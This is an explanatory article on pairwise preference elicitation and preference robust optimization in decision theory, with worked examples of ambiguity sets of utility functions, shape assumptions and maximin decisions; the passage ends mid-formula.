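# Pairwise preference elicitation: using choices between two options to narrow down a decision maker's utility or choice function

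## Background: knowing someone's preferences only in part

Pairwise preference elicitation is a method for learning about someone's preferences by offering two options at a time and asking which one they prefer. Analysts in decision theory and operations research use it when the right decision depends on how a person, a firm or a public body weighs risk against reward, or one good feature against another. A few answers cannot determine those preferences completely, but each answer rules out some possible descriptions of them. The analyst can then look for a decision that does acceptably well under all the descriptions that remain.

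*Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that plans to invest in Europe. The company rates each possible investment on market environment, profitability and market share, any of which may be random. It can state some general principles, such as that less competitive markets and higher profits are better. But it cannot give a formula for how much market share it would give up for a little more profit or a little less risk. To learn about these trade-offs, an analyst could describe pairs of hypothetical investments to the company's managers and ask which of each pair they prefer. The company is the decision maker, the body whose preferences the decision should serve, and the managers are the respondents.

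Most research on decisions under uncertainty is about uncertainty in the outside world, such as market returns, customer demand or the weather. In the company's case, its own preferences are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues give three possible causes: people cannot state their preferences precisely, models of human behaviour are inaccurate, and records of past choices are scarce. They also warn that the best decision can be very sensitive to the preferences the analyst assumes, so a wrong guess may lead to a much worse choice.

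### Prospects and expected utility

A prospect is an option with uncertain outcomes, such as a lottery or a portfolio. A sure outcome is a prospect in which one result has probability 1. Four amounts of money, 0, 25, 50 and 100, can illustrate most of the theory. For example, an even chance of 0 or 100 is a prospect, and so is 25 for certain.

The standard account of rational choice among prospects, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, rests on four axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Independence concerns mixtures of prospects. If the person prefers A to B, they should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third prospect R to a coin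 toss between B and R, because R is the same in both. Continuity requires that a small enough change in the probabilities does not overturn a strict preference.

A person who meets all four conditions behaves as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and ranked prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The function u that assigns the numbers is the person's utility function. The even chance of 0 or 100 has expected utility ½u(0) + ½u(100), and the person takes 25 for certain instead if u(25) is larger.

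Preferences determine the utility function only up to its scale and its zero. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number a and adding a constant b changes the expected utility of every prospect from E[u] to aE[u] + b, so the order of the prospects stays the same. Utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four amounts therefore describe the same person as utilities of 10, 20, 25 and 30. Analysts remove this freedom by normalization, which means fixing the function at one or two reference points. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the common convention of giving the lowest outcome utility 0 and the highest utility 1. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, only u(25) and u(50) remain unknown. For example, if u(25) = 0.5, the person is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100.

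### Choice functions and ambiguity sets

A choice function, as Wu and colleagues use the term, assigns one number to a whole prospect, and the person prefers the prospect with the higher number. Expected utility supplies one family of choice functions. Another comes from the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which represents attitudes to risk by distorting probabilities instead of by a curve over money. In economics, "choice function" often refers instead to a rule that takes a menu of options and returns the one the person picks.

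The ambiguity set contains every utility function, or every choice function, that fits the analyst's starting assumptions and the answers so far. "Ambiguity" here refers to unknown tastes, though elsewhere in decision theory it usually refers to unknown probabilities. Suppose the analyst assumes that more money is never worse and that the decision maker is risk averse. Risk aversion makes the utility function concave, so each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. Under these two assumptions, u(25) can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 1, and u(50) anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The lower limits come from the straight line from 0 to 100, which is the utility function of someone who cares only about the average payoff.

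The worst-case value of a prospect is the lowest value that any function in the ambiguity set gives it. For a prospect X and an ambiguity set U of utility functions, it is the minimum of E[u(X)] over all u in U. In the example, 25 for certain has a worst-case value of 0.25, and 50 for certain has 0.5. The even chance of 0 or 100 also has 0.5, because normalization gives it that value under every function. If the respondent reports preferring 25 for certain to the even chance, then u(25) must be at least 0.5, so the worst-case value of 25 for certain rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

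### Unknown preferences and incomplete preferences

The same set of functions can describe two different situations, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. A person may have a complete preference that outsiders have identified only in part, or may be intrinsically indecisive and unable to rank some pairs of options.

If a person's preference is complete but unknown, one function in the ambiguity set is the right one, and further questions can narrow the set toward it. If the person is indecisive, no such function exists, and more questions can at most recover the comparisons the person is able to make. A questionnaire that requires an answer for every pair will then record some choices that don't reflect a preference. The analyst sees only the answers and may not be able to tell which case applies.

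Doubts about completeness are as old as the theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealization. Robert Aumann considered all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Indecision between options can arise in ordinary choices, such as that of a car buyer who has to weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style, an example mentioned by Leonetti (2022) in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*.

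Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. He looked for a single utility function that respects the preferences a person does have. If the person prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two are equal. But a higher expected utility does not always mean that the person has a preference. Suppose someone prefers 50 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100 but cannot compare that even chance with 25 for certain. A function with u(0) = 0, u(25) = 0.4, u(50) = 0.7 and u(100) = 1 respects the one clear preference, but it also ranks the even chance above 25, a judgement the person does not make. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that maximizing such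 a function always leads to an option to which the person prefers no available alternative, but that the function does not show which pairs leave the person undecided. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, added stronger conditions to a theorem that was false in its original form.

A set of functions can do what a single function cannot. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that Leonetti states as follows. There is a set U of utility functions such that, for all prospects p and q,

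p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. Such a set exists exactly when the preference satisfies independence, transitivity and a continuity condition, and counts every prospect as at least as good as itself. Completeness has dropped out. A person prefers one prospect to another when the functions in U agree on it, and is undecided when they conflict. The person in the example could have a set with two members, one with u(25) = 0.4 and the other with u(25) = 0.6, both with u(50) = 0.7. Both place 50 above the even chance, and they disagree about 25. Evren compares such a person to a coalition of individuals who follow the Pareto rule, under which the group ranks one option above another only if no member objects.

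As Danan and colleagues note, the preference is complete precisely when a single function can replace the set, which brings back the ordinary theory. The set is also essentially unique, although analysts can rescale its members, add constants to them or include their averages without changing the preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the theorem for outcomes that form a compact space, such as a closed interval of money amounts, and asked whether it also holds for arbitrary outcomes when each prospect has only finitely many possible results. Leonetti shows that it does if one can list the outcomes in a finite or infinite sequence, and that it can fail otherwise. The theorem therefore applies to a questionnaire about four amounts of money.

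All of this concerns tastes, but someone may also be undecided because the probabilities are unclear. In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Questions about prospects with stated probabilities address only tastes.

### What an analyst can rank without asking anything

An analyst can rank some prospects before asking any questions, because one is at least as good as the other under every function in the set. If the analyst assumes only that more money is never worse, U contains every increasing utility function. One prospect has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its expected utility is at least as high under all of these functions. Equivalently, for every amount of money, the first prospect offers at least as high a chance of yielding that amount or more, which the analyst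 can check without using utilities. For example, an even chance of 25 or 100 dominates an even chance of 0 or 100.

Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among the increasing functions that are also concave, which represent people who dislike risk. This set is smaller, so agreement is easier to reach. Every concave function gives 50 for certain a utility of at least 0.5, so 50 for certain dominates the even chance of 0 or 100 at second order. It does not dominate at first order, because someone who enjoys gambling might have u(50) = 0.3. Neither kind of dominance can rank 25 for certain against the even chance, because some risk-averse people would take the 25 and others would gamble.

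Stochastic dominance is therefore the case where the ambiguity set is built from general assumptions about the shape of the utility function, without any of the decision maker's answers. It leaves many pairs unranked because its conclusions must hold for everyone who fits those assumptions. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, present their method as an extension of this framework that keeps the shape assumptions and adds preferences between particular lotteries. Each added preference can rule out utility functions but never add any, and the analyst can rank more pairs when fewer functions remain.

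### From one fitted curve to a set of functions

The older practice is to estimate a single utility function. The analyst asks for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that the person considers as good as given prospects, and then fits a curve to the answers. Suppose the respondent considers 25 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, and 50 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 25 or 100. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, these answers give u(25) = 0.5 and u(50) = 0.75. The analyst then chooses a convenient family of curves, perhaps power functions of the form (x/100)^β. Setting β = 0.5 matches the first answer but puts u(50) at about 0.71, which implies that the respondent prefers the even chance of 25 or 100 to 50 for certain, although they said the two were equally good. The analyst has asked for exact numbers, which people may find hard to give, and then overridden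 one of them to fit the formula.

Wu and colleagues construct a case in which such a formula leads to the wrong prediction. An imaginary customer rates mobile phones on nine features. The customer's true choice function gives the first phone a score of 1.980 and the second 1.970, but a power utility function with an exponent of 0.821 gives them 1.723 and 1.724, which reverses the order. Wu and colleagues present this as a failure of expected utility to capture the customer's preferences. That seems too strong, because the true choice function is the certainty equivalent of an expected utility and ranks phones exactly as that expected utility would. The error comes from using the power family. The two phones are also nearly tied, so the example shows that a fitted curve can reverse a ranking but not how often this would matter.

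Analysts worked with partial information well before the current methods were developed. *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information*, published in *Operations Research* in 1993, described a procedure in which the decision maker gives only bounds on the certainty equivalent of a simple lottery and a series of strict preferences between pairs of payoff lists. The decision maker could also leave the probabilities partly unspecified.

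Wu and colleagues trace the use of the worst function in a set to Maccheroni's *Maxmin under risk* (2002). Maccheroni identified the conditions under which a person ranks prospects by their worst-case expected utility, so that p is at least as good as q if and only if the minimum of E_p[u] over the set is at least the minimum of E_q[u]. Unlike in the similar theorem that Maccheroni later proved with Dubra and Ok, the preference here is complete, because two worst-case values can always be compared. The interpretation is that a conservative person who is unsure how to value the outcomes acts on the most pessimistic valuation. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) model a person who compares worst-case certainty equivalents. The set of utilities behind this cautious, complete ranking can also represent an incomplete preference.

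In these models the caution is part of the person's own preference, whereas in Armbruster and Delage's work it comes from the analyst, who does not know the decision maker's utility function and guards against the worst one that fits the evidence. The decision maker may have an ordinary utility function and no special taste for pessimism. Wu and colleagues credit Armbruster and Delage with first developing preference robust optimization, which chooses the decision that performs best under the worst function in the ambiguity set. Their set can combine answers to pairwise comparisons with assumptions about the function's shape, such as risk aversion, S-shaped utility (typically convex for losses and concave for gains) and prudence (associated with saving more when future income becomes riskier). They also showed how to put the resulting problems into a form that computers can solve efficiently.

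Hu and Mehrotra (2015), in *Robust decision making over a set of random targets or risk-averse utilities*, developed a similar method by treating utility functions as probability distributions. An increasing utility function that runs from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, so one can read u(x) as the probability that x meets a random target, and expected utility as the overall probability of meeting it. Uncertainty about preferences then becomes uncertainty about the target's distribution, which researchers already had tools to handle. Their ambiguity set can incorporate certainty equivalents, pairwise comparisons, and upper and lower bounds on the utility function and its slope.

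An analyst who has a good first guess at the utility function can also build such a set by the nominal approach. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* describes this approach, in which the set includes all utility functions close to the guess. Pairwise questions need no first guess. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) extends them to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities as well as outcomes, so each answer narrows down two functions together. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) lays out the basic procedure. The analyst constructs an initial ambiguity set, designs a question, observes the choice and removes the functions that conflict with it, then designs the next question for the smaller set.

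## Building the set of plausible utility functions

The analyst first defines the ambiguity set by making assumptions about the shape of the utility function. Each answer then adds an inequality that the function has to satisfy. In the running example, let a = u(25) and b = u(50), so that every candidate function is a point (a, b) in the plane. Most assumptions and answers restrict the candidates to one side of a straight line.

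### Assumptions made before the first question

Normalization is the weakest assumption. It excludes only decision makers who are indifferent between the lowest and highest outcomes, because rescaling cannot make equal utilities different.

If a utility function is increasing, more is at least as good as less, so 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1. Few people would dispute this for money, since anyone who receives more than they want can give the rest away. The assumption is less safe for outcomes such as the temperature of a room or the length of a holiday, where more is better only up to a point. Researchers usually require only that the function never decreases, so extra money may add no utility over some ranges.

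If the utility function is concave, its slope never rises, so the utilities of the four amounts satisfy a/25 ≥ (b − a)/25 ≥ (1 − b)/50, which simplifies to b ≤ 2a and 3b ≥ 1 + 2a. People's willingness to buy insurance and their reluctance to take fair bets both support assuming concavity. But the assumption excludes people who enjoy gambling, and someone who has to repay a debt of 50 tomorrow. That person may prefer an even chance of getting 50 or nothing over a certain 25, because 25 doesn't settle the debt.

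Concavity also makes the computations easier. Hu and Mehrotra assumed it and obtained a linear program, which computers solve quickly. *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set* (Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra, 2012) allows any increasing function and needs a program with thousands of yes-or-no variables. In one of its portfolio problems, with 26,400 such variables, the solver had not finished after ten hours. Easier computation is a practical reason to assume risk aversion, but it isn't evidence that a particular decision maker is risk averse.

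An S-shaped function is convex below a reference point and concave above it. The main argument for it comes from prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of choice under risk, in which people typically avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. The analyst has to know the reference point. If it is 0, all four amounts are gains and the S-shape is the same as concavity. If the respondent expected 50, making that the reference point, then 0 and 25 are losses and the function is convex between 0 and 50, which gives b ≥ 2a. Concavity requires b ≤ 2a, so the two assumptions agree only when b = 2a.

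A person is prudent if their marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money, is a convex function of money. For a risk-averse person, this means marginal utility falls steeply at first and more gently later. Such a person minds a given risk less when they are richer, which is plausible for many people. Prudence rules out a = 0.5 and b = 1, even though those values are increasing and concave, because they describe a person whose utility rises steadily up to 50 and then stops rising, so marginal utility stays level and then drops suddenly to zero.

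The last common assumption is a limit L on the slope, known as a Lipschitz bound, so a small change in money can change utility only a little. With L = 0.03 per unit of money, a can be at most 0.75, which rules out the utility functions of people who care almost exclusively about getting the first 25. The bound also rules out functions that jump, such as one with utility 0 below a target and 1 above it, and the power function (x/100)^0.5, whose slope grows without limit as x approaches 0. Analysts use the bound mainly for mathematical reasons, including controlling the approximation errors described below. It is hard to choose a reasonable L for a given person, so a large value is safer.

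If any of these assumptions is wrong, it could exclude the decision maker's true function at the start, and no later answer can bring it back.

### Turning an answer into an inequality

Suppose the respondent prefers prospect W to prospect Y. W has outcomes w₁, …, w_m with probabilities p₁, …, p_m, and Y has outcomes y₁, …, y_n with probabilities q₁, …, q_n. If the respondent's preferences follow expected utility, the answer means E[u(W)] ≥ E[u(Y)], or written out:

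p₁u(w₁) + … + p_m u(w_m) ≥ q₁u(y₁) + … + q_n u(y_n).

The analyst wrote the question and so knows all the probabilities. Only the utilities are unknown, and each is simply multiplied by a known number. The inequality is therefore linear in the utilities, even though utility may be a nonlinear function of money.

A strict preference would give a strict inequality, but analysts normally use ≥ so that the set includes its boundary and a worst function exists. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, by Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), instead requires the utility of a strictly preferred outcome to exceed that of the other outcome by at least some small number δ. The analyst can read δ as the smallest difference worth taking into account.

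A respondent who answers "no preference" may find the two prospects equally good or may be unable to decide. If they find them equally good, the analyst can replace ≥ with an equals sign, which is a strong restriction. If they can't decide, the answer gives no information about the function. The formula in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* multiplies both sides of the inequality by 1 when the respondent chooses W, by −1 when they choose Y and by 0 when they express no preference. Multiplying by 0 leaves 0 ≥ 0, so the answer adds no restriction in either case. This is cautious, but it loses information when the respondent is indifferent.

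Combining several answers also assumes that they all reflect the same utility function. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* drops this assumption for investors who make repeated decisions. An investor may accept more volatility in a rising market than in a falling one, and so answer the same question differently. The method therefore uses a separate ambiguity set for each history of the market, which is more realistic but requires answers that apply to each history.

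The inequality stays linear under some alternatives to expected utility. In cumulative prospect theory, the value of a prospect is a weighted sum, with distorted probabilities in place of the real ones. *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2021) builds a set of value functions from pairwise comparisons while holding the distortion fixed, so the weights are still known numbers. If the distortion is also unknown, the inequality contains products of two unknowns and is no longer linear.

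Linearity makes the ambiguity set convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. If u and v both satisfy an inequality, so does 0.3u + 0.7v, because its inequality is the same weighted average of theirs. Averaging also preserves every shape assumption above, except that two S-shaped functions with different reference points can have an average with two separate steep stretches, which is not an S-shape. In the S-shaped case, the set is therefore convex only if the analyst has fixed the reference point.

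With finitely many outcomes, the set is defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so it is a polyhedron, or a polygon in two dimensions. Because expected utility is linear in the unknowns, it reaches its lowest value over a bounded polyhedron at a corner. The analyst can therefore find the worst-case value of a prospect by checking the corners or, in larger problems, by linear programming.

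### One respondent, two answers

If the respondent's utility function is increasing and concave, the two concavity inequalities and the limit b ≤ 1 leave a triangle with corners (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). At the first corner, the respondent cares only about the average payoff. At the second, they gain nothing from payoffs above 50, and at the third, nothing from payoffs above 25.

The analyst first offers a choice between 50 for certain and a 70% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. The respondent takes the 50. The gamble has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the utility of 50 is b ≥ 0.7. The respondent then prefers a 50% chance of 100 to 25 for certain, so the utility of 25 is a ≤ 0.5. The table shows how the region of plausible values for a and b shrinks.

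| Information used | Corners of the region, as (a, b) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Increasing and concave | (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) | 0.125 |
| The above, and b ≥ 0.7 | (0.35, 0.7), (0.55, 0.7), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 0.105 |
| The above, and a ≤ 0.5 | (0.35, 0.7), (0.5, 0.7), (0.5, 1) | 0.0225 |

The final triangle has 18% of the area of the first. Area only roughly measures how much the analyst has learned, because it weights every pair (a, b) equally, and some pairs may be far more common among real people.

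The answer about 50 also gives information about 25. Concavity requires u(25) to be at least half of u(50), so the lower bound on a rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Without concavity, the same two answers would leave a rectangle in which a runs from 0 to 0.5 and b from 0.7 to 1. This rectangle is almost seven times as large as the final triangle, so much of the apparent precision comes from assuming concavity.

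If the assumption is wrong, the final triangle can exclude the person's true utility function. Consider a person with a = 0.3 and b = 0.75, perhaps someone with a debt of about 50. This person also takes 50 for certain over the 70% chance, because 0.75 is more than 0.7, and prefers the even chance of 100 to 25 for certain, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. These answers are identical to the respondent's, but the triangle does not contain this person's utility function, since b is more than 2a. The analyst cannot detect the error from the two answers.

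### A question with only one possible answer

Suppose the analyst next offers 25 for certain or a 50% chance of 50. The certain amount has utility a and the gamble has expected utility 0.5b. Every function in the triangle satisfies a ≥ 0.5b, since this is one of the two concavity inequalities. The respondent should therefore take the 25, and that answer rules out no functions. Earlier answers can also make a question redundant. A respondent who has chosen 50 for certain over a 70% chance of 100 should also choose it over a 60% chance, so the analyst has no reason to ask.

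The question about 25 cannot shrink a set built on the assumption of risk aversion, but it can test that assumption. If the respondent chooses the gamble, either the assumption is wrong or the answer is a mistake. The person with a = 0.3 and b = 0.75 would choose the gamble, because half of 0.75 is 0.375, which is more than 0.3. So would someone with an S-shaped function and a reference point of 50, unless b were exactly 2a.

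### Other information that gives linear constraints

Certainty equivalents, like pairwise comparisons, give linear constraints. If the respondent's certainty equivalent for an even chance of 0 or 100 is 25, then a = 0.5, and the final triangle shrinks to its right-hand edge, where only b is still unknown. An exact answer like this is very informative if it is correct, but if the true value of a is 0.48, it rules out the true utility function. As Hu and colleagues note, the analyst can ask for a range instead. If the respondent puts the certainty equivalent between 25 and 50, then u(25) ≤ 0.5 ≤ u(50), the same two inequalities the analyst would get by asking the respondent to compare the gamble with 25 and then with 50.

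Jansen and colleagues also use comparisons between exchanges. A respondent may judge that moving from 25 to 50 is at least as good as moving from 50 to 100, which gives b − a ≥ 1 − b. This would remove about 11% of the final triangle. Under expected utility, the inequality is equivalent to preferring 50 for certain over an even chance of 25 or 100. A respondent may still answer the two questions differently, because one is about the size of an improvement and the other is about a gamble. Comparing all exchanges is impractical. For ten outcomes, Jansen and colleagues count 4,950 such questions, compared with 45 for all pairs of outcomes. They propose inferring the strength of a preference from how quickly the respondent chooses, or from a label the respondent attaches to each choice.

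An analyst with a rough idea of the whole utility function can place bounds on it. Hu and colleagues require its increase over every interval of money to lie between the increases of two other functions. For smooth functions, this keeps the slope between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the analyst's rough guess is a = 0.45 and b = 0.75, so that utility rises by 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25 over the three intervals. If the true increases lie between half and twice these amounts, the last one, 1 − b, is at least 0.125, so b ≤ 0.875. This cuts off the top of the final triangle, and the other limits have no effect on it.

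*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* suggests a practical way to obtain the guess at the person's utility function. The analyst asks the person to score a few amounts of money, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and joins them with straight lines. The resulting function is the centre of the ambiguity set, and its distance from another function can be measured as the area between the two curves. The set should be larger when the scores are less trustworthy.

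Hu and Mehrotra's moment-type conditions put these kinds of evidence into one form. They use the random-target interpretation of utility, u(x) = Pr(T ≤ x), where T is the target. A moment-type condition requires

E[φ(T)] ≤ c,

where the analyst chooses the function φ and the number c. If φ(t) = t, the condition limits the average target, and if φ(t) = t², it limits the average squared target. Statisticians call such averages moments, which explains the name.

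A pairwise comparison fits this form because expected utility is the probability of reaching the target. If the respondent prefers W to Y, the analyst sets φ(t) = Pr(Y ≥ t) − Pr(W ≥ t) and c = 0. For the first question in the example, W is 50 for certain and Y is the 70% chance of 100. If the target is above 0 but no higher than 50, φ = 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If it is above 50, φ = 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The first case has probability b and the second 1 − b, so the condition is −0.3b + 0.7(1 − b) ≤ 0, which simplifies to b ≥ 0.7, as before.

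Hu and colleagues combine several kinds of condition for an imaginary investor, John, who puts $1 into index funds and could end up with anything from $0 to $2. They start from an S-shaped reference function with its reference point at $1, where John breaks even. Losses weigh twice as much as gains, so breaking even has utility 2/3. John also says that an outcome spread evenly between $0 and $2 is as good as a 50% to 55% chance of $2 and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is between 0.5 and 0.55 and his average target is between $0.90 and $1.

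The two pieces of information conflict because the reference function gives the evenly spread outcome an expected utility of about 0.59, above John's upper limit. When Hu and colleagues kept John's function close to the reference, no function satisfied all the conditions. They found an optimal portfolio only after loosening the bounds. An empty ambiguity set shows that some of the information is inconsistent, but not which piece is wrong.

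### Piecewise linear approximation

The example has only four outcomes, but an investment can return any amount within a range, so the utility function has infinitely many unknown values. Analysts usually choose a finite list of amounts, called breakpoints, treat the utilities at those amounts as the unknowns, and join them with straight lines. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) notes that methods for ranking options on several criteria have long used similar approximations.

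Under concavity, this simplification does not change the worst case as long as the breakpoints include every outcome that appears in the questions. Replacing a concave function with straight lines between the breakpoints leaves its values there unchanged, so the new function still fits all the answers. It is also still increasing and concave, and it is nowhere higher than the original, because a concave function never dips below a straight line between two of its points. For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, concavity requires u(75) to lie between 0.85 and 0.9. The straight line gives 0.85, the worst case.

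If the analyst assumes only that the function is increasing, u(75) can be anything from 0.7 to 1, so the line's 0.85 is no longer the worst case. With money rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an increasing function with slope at most L differs from its straight-line version by at most Lβ/4, where β is the largest gap between breakpoints. For L = 2, a gap of 0.5 allows an error of 0.25, and a gap of 0.05 allows 0.025. For sets built around a guess, *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* proves an error bound on the worst-case value that is also proportional to the largest gap. *Utility Preference Robust Optimization with Moment-Type Information Structure* derives error bounds for sets built from moment-type conditions, and its approximation also covers non-concave functions.

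The unknowns can also be the increases in utility between breakpoints, as in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. In the example these are v₁ = a, v₂ = b − a and v₃ = 1 − b. None can be negative if the function is increasing, and normalization makes them add up to 1, so any two determine the third. If all the outcomes of a prospect are breakpoints, its expected utility is the sum of the increases, each multiplied by the probability of reaching the upper end of its interval. A certain 50 has expected utility v₁ + v₂, and a 70% chance of 100 has expected utility 0.7(v₁ + v₂ + v₃), or 0.7.

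Questions about amounts between breakpoints can cause a more serious error. Suppose the respondent's true utilities are u(25) = 0.45, u(50) = 0.75 and u(75) = 0.95, which are concave and fit both earlier answers. The analyst offers 75 for certain or a 90% chance of 100, and the respondent takes the 75. If 75 is not a breakpoint, the analyst assumes its utility is halfway between b and 1. The answer then implies (b + 1)/2 ≥ 0.9, or b ≥ 0.8. But the true value of b is 0.75, so the analyst has ruled out the true function even though the respondent made no mistake.

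*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* avoids this by using only breakpoints as outcomes in its questions. It also describes an alternative by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who add the amounts in each question to the breakpoints and rewrite all the earlier inequalities to match. This lets the analyst ask questions that the first method rules out, but the number of unknowns grows with the questionnaire.

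### Two attributes

Many decisions depend on more than one attribute, such as profit and market share for the company investing in Europe. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, build an ambiguity set of functions u(x, y) over a rectangle of possible outcomes. They normalize utility to 0 where both attributes are lowest and 1 where both are highest. Answers to pairwise comparisons still give linear inequalities, and the set is still convex. When the outcomes vary continuously, integrals replace the sums.

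Risk aversion, however, takes a new form. Let x₁ be a lower and x₂ a higher level of profit, and y₁ and y₂ the same for market share. The condition is

u(x₁, y₁) + u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) + u(x₂, y₁).

A company that satisfies this condition likes a coin toss between high profit with low share and low profit with high share at least as much as a coin toss between high on both and low on both. The first toss guarantees one good result, while the second may give none.

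This condition neither implies concavity nor follows from it. With both attributes scaled from 0 to 1, the function x + y − xy satisfies the condition but is not concave. The function min(x, y) is concave but violates the condition. It describes attributes that are worth little without each other, such as left and right shoes, so someone with this utility function would prefer the coin toss between everything and nothing. An analyst who assumes aversion to risk between attributes therefore needs a reason to think that a good result on one attribute can partly make up for the lack of the other.

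Piecewise linear approximation also changes with two attributes. A grid of breakpoints divides the rectangle into cells, and a flat surface usually cannot match the utilities at all four corners of a cell. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore split each cell into two triangles. The choice of diagonal affects the approximation inside the cell. For example, x + y − xy has utilities 0, 1, 1 and 1 at the corners of the unit square and 0.75 at its centre. Splitting along the diagonal from the worst corner to the best gives 0.5 at the centre, and splitting along the other diagonal gives 1.

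The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of attributes. If each attribute has four levels, normalization leaves two unknown utilities for one attribute, 14 for two and 62 for three. The analyst can reduce the 14 unknowns to five by assuming that utility is the sum of a separate function for each attribute. But this turns the condition on the four corners into an equality, so the analyst has to assume that the company is indifferent between the two coin tosses.

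## Choosing a decision when many utility functions remain possible

An ambiguity set is useful only if the analyst can turn it into a recommendation. Suppose the decision maker has to choose between S, which pays 50 for certain, and M, which pays 25 or 100 with equal probability. With a = u(25) and b = u(50) as before, S has expected utility b and M has expected utility 0.5 + 0.5a. M pays 62.5 on average, but a sufficiently risk-averse person would take S.

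The respondent's two answers, b ≥ 0.7 and a ≤ 0.5, leave open whether M or S is better. If a = 0.5, M has a utility of 0.75, while S has a utility of 0.7 if b = 0.7 and 1 if b = 1. Both values of b fit everything the analyst knows, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing without knowing which is correct.

### Maximin

Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case value. Before the answers, a could be as low as 0.25 and b as low as 0.5, so the worst-case value is 0.5 for S and 0.625 for M, and maximin picks M. After the answers, the lowest possible values are a = 0.35 and b = 0.7, so the worst-case value is 0.7 for S and 0.675 for M, and maximin picks S. Learning that b is at least 0.7 raised the worst case of S by 0.2 but that of M by only 0.05, because this bound affects M only through the concavity requirement that a is at least half of b.

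With two options, the analyst can simply check the corners of the ambiguity set. An investor who divides money among many assets has infinitely many options, and the analyst has to search over decisions and utility functions together. Let X be the set of feasible decisions, and let decision x pay z_i(x) in scenario i, which has probability π_i. The maximin problem is

max over x in X of min over u in U of π₁u(z₁(x)) + … + π_n u(z_n(x)).

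A computer cannot solve this problem directly because U contains infinitely many functions. If these functions are increasing and concave, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 100, the analyst can convert the problem into one finite program.

The analyst first replaces the function with its values α_j = u(y_j) at breakpoints y₀, …, y_J. The breakpoints include 0, 100 and every amount that appears in a question. Normalization, the shape assumptions and the answers are all linear in these values, so the analyst can write them as a list of rows of the form

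D_k0 α₀ + … + D_kJ α_J ≥ d_k.

An equation such as u(100) = 1 takes two rows, one for each direction.

A payoff z_i(x) may fall between breakpoints, so the analyst also needs the lowest concave function through the chosen points, which joins them with straight lines. Its height at z equals the smallest value of vz + w for which the line with slope v ≥ 0 and intercept w lies on or above every point. For example, if a = 0.45 and b = 0.8, the lowest such line at 75 passes through (50, 0.8) and (100, 1), which gives u(75) = 0.9. Each scenario gets its own line. For a fixed decision x, the search for the worst function is then a linear program:

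minimize π₁(v₁z₁(x) + w₁) + … + π_n(v_n z_n(x) + w_n)

subject to v_i y_j + w_i ≥ α_j for every i and j, v_i ≥ 0 for every i, and all the rows above.

If x is also unknown, the objective contains products of unknowns, v_i z_i(x), and there is still a minimum inside a maximum. Duality removes both difficulties. A linear program that minimizes has a dual program that maximizes, and the two have the same optimal value whenever an optimum exists. The dual has a nonnegative multiplier for each constraint: λ_ij for the requirement that line i lies on or above point j, and μ_k for row k. The analyst can now maximize over the multipliers and the decision at once:

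maximize d₁μ₁ + … + d_K μ_K over x in X, λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0

subject to

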